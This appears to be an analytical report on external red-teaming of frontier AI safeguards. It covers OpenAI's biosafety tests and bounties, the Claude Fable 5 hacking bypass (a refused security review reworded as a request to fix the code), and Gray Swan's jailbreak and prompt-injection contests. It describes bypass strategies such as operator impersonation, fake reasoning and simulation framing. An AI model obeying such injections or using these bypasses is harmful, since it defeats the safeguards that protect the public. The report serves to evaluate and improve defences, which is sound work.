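| ChatGPT agent | 16 people with biosafety-related PhDs | – | Pre-release product with early safeguards | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk threshold |
| ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI | 40 hours | – | 3 partial bypasses |
| ChatGPT agent | UK AISI | 4 rounds | Prototypes, policy text and the monitor's reasoning | 7 universal attacks |
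| GPT-5 | 19 people with biology PhDs | About 380 hours | Programmers' interface (API) | 46 reports, 3 with practically useful content |
| GPT-5 | FAR.AI | 80 hours | API | Several partial bypasses, 1 possible full bypass with much worse answers |
| GPT-5 | Gray Swan participants | 28,367 attempts | – | 277 reports of 6 types |
| GPT-5 | UK AISI | – | Prototypes, design details and the monitor's reasoning | Several bypasses of the model's own refusals, 1 of every layer |
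| GPT-6 Astra | 4 private organisations | – | API, with feedback on which safeguards blocked an attempt | None that met OpenAI's criteria |

Neither 2025 card gives results for attacks by OpenAI's own staff on the biological safeguards. The table therefore shows what outsiders found in systems OpenAI had built and partly tested, but not how many of the flaws OpenAI already knew about.

The 16 specialists who tested ChatGPT agent chose from scoring guides that OpenAI had based on its own threat model, and tried to score as high as they could. They considered 110 of their submissions unsafe. They thought the other 69 were safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious. For each of the 16 submissions that exceeded its threshold, OpenAI either patched the flaw or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It doesn't say how many it patched, so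 it's unclear how many of the 16 exposed flaws in the safeguards rather than disagreements between the scoring guide and the policy.

The 19 biologists who attacked GPT-5 had ten days and a shared Slack channel, where they built on one another's discoveries. Sharing probably helped them find more flaws, but it rules out a capture-recapture estimate of how many they missed. OpenAI judged that three of their reports contained specific information useful for developing a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three.

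OpenAI ran a similar check on ten examples of each of the six types of Gray Swan report. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI concluded that the other two had been scored as harmful by mistake. Even if the examples were representative, blocking all 58 of the others would still be compatible with a miss rate of about 5%. Both checks also treated the reports as static attacks.

UK AISI had the chance to adapt its attacks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a cycle that began in May 2025, in which the Institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and the Institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI turned off account bans for the testers, disabled some safeguards so that the testers could attack others separately, and gave them versions of the model with certain guardrails removed.

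The Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers. Others exposed configuration faults that let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. A tester who attacked only the classifiers would have missed these faults, just as they would have missed the gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

OpenAI also tested whether it would catch people who kept attacking, which Anthropic's bounties had not done. For two days it sent the red teamers' traffic through its normal enforcement process. Every active tester was queued for human review, and staff banned their accounts. The result is encouraging, although OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the testers tried to avoid notice, as a real attacker would.

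OpenAI also recruited contractors with scientific backgrounds but no experience of biology, to test whether ChatGPT agent would help novices. They took quizzes about two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. Average scores were 50.5% with it and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so the results don't rule out a modest one. Each quiz also lasted only an hour, whereas OpenAI expects an attacker to need weeks or months.

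### Flaws before and after release

OpenAI patched all seven universal attacks that UK AISI found while testing earlier safeguards and early versions of ChatGPT agent. Three weeks after releasing the agent, OpenAI released GPT-5 with the same monitoring models and repeated the agent's test results for those models. By then UK AISI had found another jailbreak, which got past every layer protecting GPT-5. OpenAI was still patching this jailbreak when it published the GPT-5 system card.

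OpenAI argues that an ordinary user who tried to develop this jailbreak would have triggered many warnings and eventually a ban. UK AISI agrees that the safeguards improved substantially during the collaboration. Near the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they triggered many flags while searching for it.

Testers kept finding flaws after release. CAISI, the US institute, found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent, which involved control of the computer the agent was using rather than biology. CAISI at first thought the product's design made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a prompt injection into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The attack required knowledge of both conventional software security and AI, which CAISI's testers had. The automated method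 that UK AISI used against Anthropic's classifiers also beat GPT-5's input filter.

OpenAI has published two totals for its testing hours, and it is unclear whether they refer to the same hours. The GPT-5 card reports more than 5,000 hours by over 400 outside testers across all its red-teaming campaigns, including those on violent attacks and prompt injection. A month later, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing of its biological safeguards alone. The biological testing hours that OpenAI itemises in the two 2025 cards add up to about 500, though the cards give no hours for several campaigns.

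### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gives less detail about the private organisations that tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. All four had worked with OpenAI before and knew its policies and safeguards. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then rated its severity partly by how much it weakened the model's abilities. The organisations found none that met the criteria. OpenAI doesn't report how many people took part or how many hours they spent, so it's unclear how much of that result to credit to the safeguards. It also explains the criteria mainly with an example from cybersecurity and doesn't say how much of the effort went into biology.

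OpenAI's own automated red teaming of Astra found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write software exploits, and the company then added countermeasures. Its red teamers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which the API does not reveal. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours, counting only the target model's computation. Hired outsiders reported no successes, but the results aren't directly comparable because OpenAI may have fixed the flaws before the outsiders began and may have counted successes differently.

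SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra on its own list of requests that it thought a model should refuse. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of them, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test of the model without the monitor, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of requests that could have either harmful or legitimate uses, compared with 94.3% and 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

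This gap doesn't prove that OpenAI overstated the model's safety. SecureBio may want models to refuse requests that OpenAI allows, and it counts any substantive answer as a failure, whereas OpenAI accepts answers that are general enough to be harmless. SecureBio has also noted that the answers models give vary a lot in risk. Still, an outside group using its own list got a much less favourable result than the developer, and reusing OpenAI's list would have hidden that disagreement.

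### How long an expert needs

UK AISI also measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes, while the second took more than seven hours. The Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

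The 40-fold increase compares two different tasks. For the first system, the expert found and applied a jailbreak that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it. For the second, the expert had to develop a new one. Checking a list of known attacks could have prevented the first break but not the second. Two systems are also too few to establish a trend, and the Institute doesn't name either.

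The measure also depends on the attacker's skill. Davies (2025), a UK AISI researcher, calls the measure "pretty rough" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* and says the Institute's attackers have become more sophisticated each time defenders have made progress. If so, seven hours of the later team's work was a stronger attack than seven hours of the earlier team's, and the figures may understate how much the safeguards improved. A novice would probably need far longer than either team.

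Differences within a single model are easier to interpret. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The companies had put extra work into a narrow set of biological requests. Among recent models from different companies, jailbreak times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies attributes the improvement in resistance mainly to investment in safeguards rather than smarter models. In a competition the Institute ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks.

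These differences help explain why news of a jailbreak can appear within days of a reassuring system card. SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 after its release, despite the 5,000 hours of red teaming. A jailbreak that got the model to help with a less protected kind of request would provide little evidence about how well the biological safeguards work.

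### Hired people against automated attacks

In 2024 Scale AI, which does commercial red teaming, hired experienced testers to attack several published defences through an ordinary chat window. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, by Li, Han and colleagues, compared their success with that of six automated methods. Up to three testers tried each of 240 harmful requests. Each tester had at most 30 minutes per request and could not see the others' attempts. Human reviewers and a language model checked the successes.

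The table shows the share of test requests on which each kind of attack succeeded. The combined column counts a request as a success if any of the six automated methods succeeded on it.

| Defence | People | Automated attacks combined | Best automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
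| RMU | 51.2% | 25.6% | 11.6% |

The first two defences had looked strong against automated attacks, but people beat them on more than half of the requests. DeRTa was already weak against automated attacks. People also succeeded on 70.4% of requests against CYGNET, a closed commercial model whose developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. Li and colleagues could not run the automated attacks on CYGNET themselves, so they warn against comparing those two figures directly. Successful human attacks on the four chat defences took 13 to 17 minutes on average.

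People had a large advantage because they could adjust each message to the last reply, while the automated methods had to succeed with a single message. The study therefore can't separate the effect of human ingenuity from that of a longer conversation. Li and colleagues knew of Crescendo, an automated attack that does hold conversations, but left it out because its code was not yet available. On the other hand, two of the automated methods had white-box access, which the people lacked. In either case, the defences were vulnerable to attacks carried out over a conversation, and the usual tests didn't cover such attacks.

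RMU, a different kind of defence, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. Li and colleagues tested it with 43 questions about biology that could have harmful uses. Their testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and stopped after a total of 240 hours. The testers succeeded on 22 questions, or about one every 11 hours. The researchers suspect that attacks on such technical material may require specialists, which supports OpenAI's decision to recruit biologists.

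The testers classified their successful attacks using a list of tactics that Scale AI had built over dozens of commercial projects. The study produced 537 successful jailbreaks, which the company published, without sensitive material, so that other developers could use them.

### How independent a hired tester is

In describing its plans for biology, OpenAI said that outside experts can find problems "no single organization could catch alone". For that to work, the experts must think differently from the developer. But all 16 specialists who tested ChatGPT agent had worked on OpenAI's earlier biological red teams, and many of the biologists who tested GPT-5 had worked on other tests of its models. Experienced testers waste less time, but they may also return to methods that worked before and that the developer has since learned to block.

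Professional testers can be a narrow group. Scale AI's were all native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees, and most had already tested at least three leading language models. A defence that failed in another language could easily have passed their tests.

Developers also reuse testers' attacks in their own tests. OpenAI used difficult prompts from the specialists' work on ChatGPT agent to measure how often the model responded safely without help from the monitor. The agent scored 87.9%, and GPT-5 later scored 92.1% on the same set. The specialists had written those prompts to attack ChatGPT agent, so they were static attacks when OpenAI used them on GPT-5.

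OpenAI usually chose the target as well. It wrote the scoring guides for its hired biologists and supplied the queries that the government institutes used on ChatGPT agent. This makes results easier to compare and keeps testers focused on the most serious dangers. Outside experts, including some from SecureBio, had helped write OpenAI's threat model, but any gap in it could still have carried over into the tests.

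Government institutes depend less on the developer than hired experts do, because the developer doesn't choose their staff and they can publish their own findings. But they work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements and need its cooperation to get the deep access that made their tests so productive. UK AISI also doesn't name the systems in its time comparisons, so a buyer can't tell which company's safeguards failed in 10 minutes.

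OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on biological safeguards because the full version could help attackers, a concern that applies to any tester. *Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a US group that works on nuclear and biological threats, nevertheless praised the ChatGPT agent card for its transparency and extensive outside testing. The card is unusually informative about how many attacks testers found, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI's account of how serious those attacks were.

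The company's biological bug bounties are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applications from people with experience in red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Participants had to find one prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer all ten test questions. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set the same target for GPT-5. For GPT-5.5, released in 2026, OpenAI reduced the number of questions to five and offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That bounty covered the model only in the Codex desktop app, lasted about three months, and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

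The forum post criticises these terms because people without a record in the field may still have good ideas, and the application process gives them little chance to show it. It suggests letting newcomers prove their skill in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive. It also objects to the secrecy around OpenAI's separate public safety bounty, which by then had rewarded six vulnerabilities. According to the post, the most likely explanation for this low number is that the systems were already fairly robust, but outsiders can't rule out that few people took part or that the company rejected valid reports to save money.

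The post recommends that developers publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons, but leave out anything that would help an attacker. That would not satisfy every critic, because the details a company has to remove are sometimes the most informative part of a rejected report. OpenAI could also state how many people applied to each biological bounty, how many it admitted, how long they worked and how many reports it rejected. Publishing these facts carries much less risk because it doesn't require describing any attacks.

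## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: a bypass reported within days of release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after what it described as thousands of hours of red teaming. Three days later the US government restricted access to the model because researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards against hacking. When Fable 5 refused to look for security flaws in some code, the researchers asked it to repair the code instead.

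Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Anyone could use Fable 5, so Anthropic added extra classifiers modelled on the two-stage design of Constitutional Classifiers++. If the classifiers block a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

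### What testers attacked before the release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes the tests of these safeguards. Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, creating ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that slightly older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failed attack would be evidence of strong safeguards rather than a lack of skill in the model. Most testers worked from these tasks. Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once, and a task-specific jailbreak as one that unblocks a single task.

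In the table, "similar safeguards" means a version of Opus 4.8 with nearly the same classifiers as Fable 5. A dash means Anthropic didn't specify.

| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Final Fable 5 safeguards | A few hours, then about 2 days | Jailbreak for single messages, partly extended to longer tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | 2 task-specific jailbreaks |
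| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | At least 10 days | 1 browser exploit and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | – | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | – | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Final Fable 5 safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single messages |
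| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

None of these testers found a universal jailbreak, but the evidence about Fable 5 itself was weaker than the launch publicity suggested. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that an external bounty had produced none in "over 1,000 hours of testing". In the system card, Anthropic says the public bounty involved "on the order of" 1,000 hours, and its participants attacked Opus 4.8. That is about 36 seconds per attempt, so many were probably quick retries. Participants also couldn't connect automated tools to the model or go back a step after the classifiers blocked them. The private bounty did use Fable 5, but there were few attempts because Anthropic restricted who could enter and time was short.

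Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the total testing time as "thousands of hours" and lists the US government among the testers. The system card doesn't break down that total or attribute any results to the US government.

UK AISI's result was the least reassuring. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. UK AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because its testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying the automated technique that UK AISI had used against Anthropic's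 earlier classifiers, and got some single-message answers but no universal jailbreak.

Author overlap was highest in Anthropic's own test. The company had trained the classifiers on examples resembling the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and then on attacks written by its automated red-teamers. The attacker in the table was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safety training, which Anthropic had built to help improve the classifiers. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards. It completed 5% against Fable 5, but some of that large drop may reflect how well the classifiers had learned to recognize this attacker's methods.

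Anthropic also tested how often the classifiers detected undisguised hacking. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs of ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. They flagged these runs after an average of 27 turns.

### The order and the suspension

The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone's access. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the US think tank CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

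Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the administration's version, which David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, published the next day. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted abilities. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic's statement mentions no such request. The company wrote that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

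The partner was Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and provides much of its computing. Amazon therefore had a financial interest in the model's success, which is unusual for an outside tester. In the Fortune article *‘Fix this code’*, Kahn (2026) notes that it remained unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards and when it first told Anthropic.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier.

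### An old technique aimed at an untested request

The fullest public description of the bypass comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped create Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic had privately sent her the Amazon report for an opinion. In a passage from The Atlantic quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog (2026), she says Anthropic was not paying for the work.

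Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives Moussouris's account. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos 5 and an Opus model to review the code for security problems. Fable 5 refused, and the researchers then asked for the code to be fixed. They took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, so others had little chance to check this account.

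Amazon's researchers got through by rewording requests in the ordinary product, at almost no cost. Rewording is one of the oldest ways around a safeguard, and Anthropic had already seen it work in the public bounty. Both successes there involved reframing a question, and both were on simpler tasks that defenders as well as attackers might want done. ALICE had also found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently, so two groups of outsiders had seen signs of weakness in this area before the release.

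The tests gave testers no reason to pursue those signs. A tester who had persuaded the model to repair a file would have completed none of the offensive tasks that Anthropic described, and would probably not have reported a jailbreak. But a model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so a request for a repair can give an attacker much the same information as a request for a security review. The classifiers treated the two requests differently. Testers with a list of attacks to carry out were unlikely to notice this, though a programmer with no interest in jailbreaks could have come across it during ordinary work.

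Anthropic may have known about the difference and accepted it. After the suspension, Anthropic published a list of the uses its classifiers should block or allow, which classes fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign. If Anthropic applied the same policy before the release, the bypass exposed a disagreement over which uses to block as much as a failure to anticipate the attack. Because the list was published later, it doesn't establish what the earlier policy was.

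### What the bypass unlocked

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company tried the examples from the Amazon report on other models, and that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic names could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing repairs. The two accounts may describe the same output, since a script that checks a repair may have to trigger the original flaw.

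These comparisons are good evidence about the examples in the report, but weaker evidence of what the same wording might have produced from harder code. The researchers used known and planted flaws, which are convenient because the tester knows the right answers. The greater danger would be a serious flaw that no other model could find, and measuring that would require trying the technique on code whose flaws are still unknown. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe such a test.

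Sacks thought a bypass of the barrier around a "cyberweapon" was serious almost by definition, and pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one. That argument depends on whether the bypass gave access to what makes Mythos dangerous. Mythos was notable for finding several vulnerabilities by itself and combining them into a complete attack. Nothing in the published accounts of the Amazon report suggests that Fable 5 did this.

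The administration may have had other reasons for acting. The news outlet Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the Fable jailbreak.

Moussouris rejected the word "bypass". Defenders need a model to find a flaw, fix it and test the repair, and Moussouris thought Fable 5 had simply done that. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Kahn, they argued that other models could review code in a similar way and that Fable 5's protections were already so strict that security specialists had joked about them on launch day.

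CNAS did not take a position on how serious the flaw was. It blamed the crisis partly on the lack of a settled procedure, and recommended that government agencies receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models, and then respond in proportion to the risk. In this case, Anthropic made the comparison with other models itself, after the government had acted.

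### The new classifier

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained another classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. It says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic produced this figure itself and doesn't say how many prompts it tried or how much they differed from the originals.

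The result is also for a static attack. The Amazon researchers succeeded by changing their request after a refusal, and an attacker blocked by the new classifier could do the same. A more informative test would give people who had not helped train the classifier several days to try to get the same kind of help with any wording they liked. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government institute, tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but does not give their methods or success rates.

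Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model less useful for defence. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Some of these are probably requests that Anthropic's own list classes as benign. The company had already chosen to block many harmless requests as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and it argues that most jailbreaks of Fable 5 would unlock only requests within this margin. The Amazon bypass fits that description if Anthropic's tests of the other models are right.

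### A draft scale for severity

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The rating combines scores on four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little work and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a real attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn of the technique. The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level and may then raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but may not lower it. If the capability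 gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

CNAS proposes four criteria of its own, which overlap with Anthropic's:

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the material or behaviour it unlocks? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it work for one answer, a conversation or a long task? | – | Depth |
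| How much work does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponization | – |
| How easily can other people get or reproduce it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth would have helped describe UK AISI's jailbreak, which worked on single messages but only sometimes on longer tasks. Anthropic's draft, however, compares the jailbreak with existing tools more explicitly.

The dispute over the Amazon bypass was largely about capability gain. The bypass needed little skill and was easy to discover, so it would score high on at least one of the last two criteria. But if any widely available model can do the same work, as Anthropic says, the capability gain is zero and the other scores don't matter. If the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities, as Sacks said, it would rank near the top of the scale.

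Because discoverability counts toward severity, a well-known technique is rated as more severe than a novel one, other things being equal. A technique that everyone knows gets the full score for discoverability, while one that specialists took months to develop and have kept secret gets zero. This makes sense for deciding how fast to respond, because more people can use the well-known technique. But a developer looking for blind spots in its testing may learn more from the secret one.

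A severity rating can also change while the attack stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now be rated CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw. If testers had missed the jailbreak in 2021, today's lower rating would not change why they missed it. Likewise, a low rating for the Amazon bypass would not show that Anthropic's tests had been thorough.

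The draft leaves much to the scorer's judgement, particularly which tools to compare against. A developer rating a jailbreak of its own model has an interest in finding that other models can do the same thing. The scale would be more persuasive if someone else did the rating, which is roughly what CNAS wants the government to do. Anthropic has asked for criticism of the draft, and its system card for Mythos 5.1, a later version of the model, links to the post that sets out the draft.

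### Other claims about Fable 5

Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator also reported a bypass, announcing on X that a method using several AI agents had "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny published screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what was supposedly the model's hidden system prompt.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information that was already public. Anthropic said Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is a known weakness of nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous material past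 those classifiers.

Both sides could be partly right. Getting a model to answer after it has refused is a jailbreak of its refusal training, even if the classifiers would still have stopped a more dangerous answer. Only Anthropic has the records that would show which model wrote each answer, so outsiders can't check the company's most specific objection.

0DIN, a company that pays outside researchers for attacks on AI systems, ran its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 on the first day. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the test short, so the number for Fable 5 may be higher. 0DIN sells security testing, and Hall doesn't say how large the catalogue is or what the 11 jailbreaks made the model do. Hall blames Pliny's post for the government's order, but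 Anthropic attributes the order to the Amazon report.

If the 11 did unlock something harmful, a longer checklist could have prevented it, because they were all known before the release. Anthropic's unnamed partner had tried 30 public jailbreaks without success, but only on requests related to hacking. 0DIN may have used different attacks, different requests or a lower bar for success.

An academic-style test with a much wider range of requests appeared on 16 June. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three AI judges voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the researchers concluded that the overall averages understated the remaining weakness.

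By the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though expert testers were still looking for one. The company opened a new programme on HackerOne for security researchers to report possible hacking-related jailbreaks of the restored model.

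## Public competitions: many attackers, and how many new ideas

Bug bounties like Anthropic's new programme mostly suit people with security experience. Public competitions admit almost anyone and can produce hundreds of thousands of attacks in a few weeks. But many of those attacks can be variations on a few ideas, and organisers usually count the successful attacks without checking how many were new.

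### Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest

Gray Swan's online Arena, which supplied testers for GPT-5, also hosts some of the largest public competitions. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models there. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, led by Andy Zou of the Circuit Breakers team, describes the results. Entrants tried to make simulated agents break their rules in 44 scenarios, for example by getting a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. They could write to the agent directly or hide an injection in something it read.

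Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, but that is the share of user sessions, which can each contain several attempts. Injections worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. Every model failed at least once in every scenario.

The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest, to see how far attacks carried over between models. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten per scenario broke nearly all of them on most models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models carried over best, and models from the same company tended to have the same weaknesses.

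Some entrants wrote templates that needed only a new task inserted. One template worked in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One of the most common strategies was to disguise the attacker's text as instructions from the system's operator, and variants of it worked against every model in every scenario. A developer who knew only this old strategy could therefore have found at least one failure in each scenario by trying enough variants.

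### The injection contest

In late 2025 Gray Swan held a contest for prompt injections only, with the UK and US government institutes and several AI companies. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and usually also keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The contest had a $40,000 prize pool and 41 scenarios, which covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer screen.

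Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Entrants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results and Gemini in all 37. Dziemian and colleagues had asked companies to turn off any separate filters, so these figures apply to the models rather than the products people use.

The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open Chinese model, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some attacks failed when repeated on the model they had beaten, so chance explains part of why attacks failed on other models. Even so, attacks that beat a vulnerable model seem to be a poor guide to the weaknesses of a more robust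 one.

### Counting ideas instead of attacks

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attacks by strategy. One model labelled each attack with up to eight strategies, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. A clustering program sorted these into nearly 1,000 groups. Another model condensed the groups into a short list, which the researchers checked by hand before settling on 27 strategies.

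The most common strategy, giving the agent a plausible reason for the harmful action, appeared in about half of all attempts and, judging from its 3.5% success rate, in just over half of the successes. Impersonating someone with authority appeared in about 41% of attempts. The average attempt combined four strategies, so these shares overlap and we cannot credit each success to one idea.

Success rates for 24 of the 27 strategies fell between 3.0% and 4.3%, so the choice of strategy made little difference by itself. Much probably depended on the wording and how well the attack fitted the agent's task. Fake reasoning, in which the attacker writes text that looks like the model's own thoughts, had the highest rate. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had described it several months earlier. Dziemian and colleagues call the next two most successful strategies classic social engineering.

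The list of 27 is a good summary of what most people tried, but a poor tool for finding new ideas. A technique that one entrant invented and used a dozen times could easily have disappeared when the researchers reduced 1,000 clusters to 27.

The 50 most active people, about 11% of entrants, made roughly 88% of the attempts and had a similar share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues also searched for near-copies that worked in at least three scenarios and found five groups of them. The largest contained 63 attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation and supplied a fake control panel. They worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One person wrote all 63, and three other people each wrote one of the next three groups. Nine people contributed to the fifth group, so they may have discovered the technique independently, although they could have learned it from the same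 source.

The five groups contained only 117 attacks, so most successes were not close copies that spread across several scenarios. The totals still include a lot of reuse. The organisers removed an attack as a duplicate only if the entrant had already used identical text on the same model in the same scenario, so changing one character would have made it count again.

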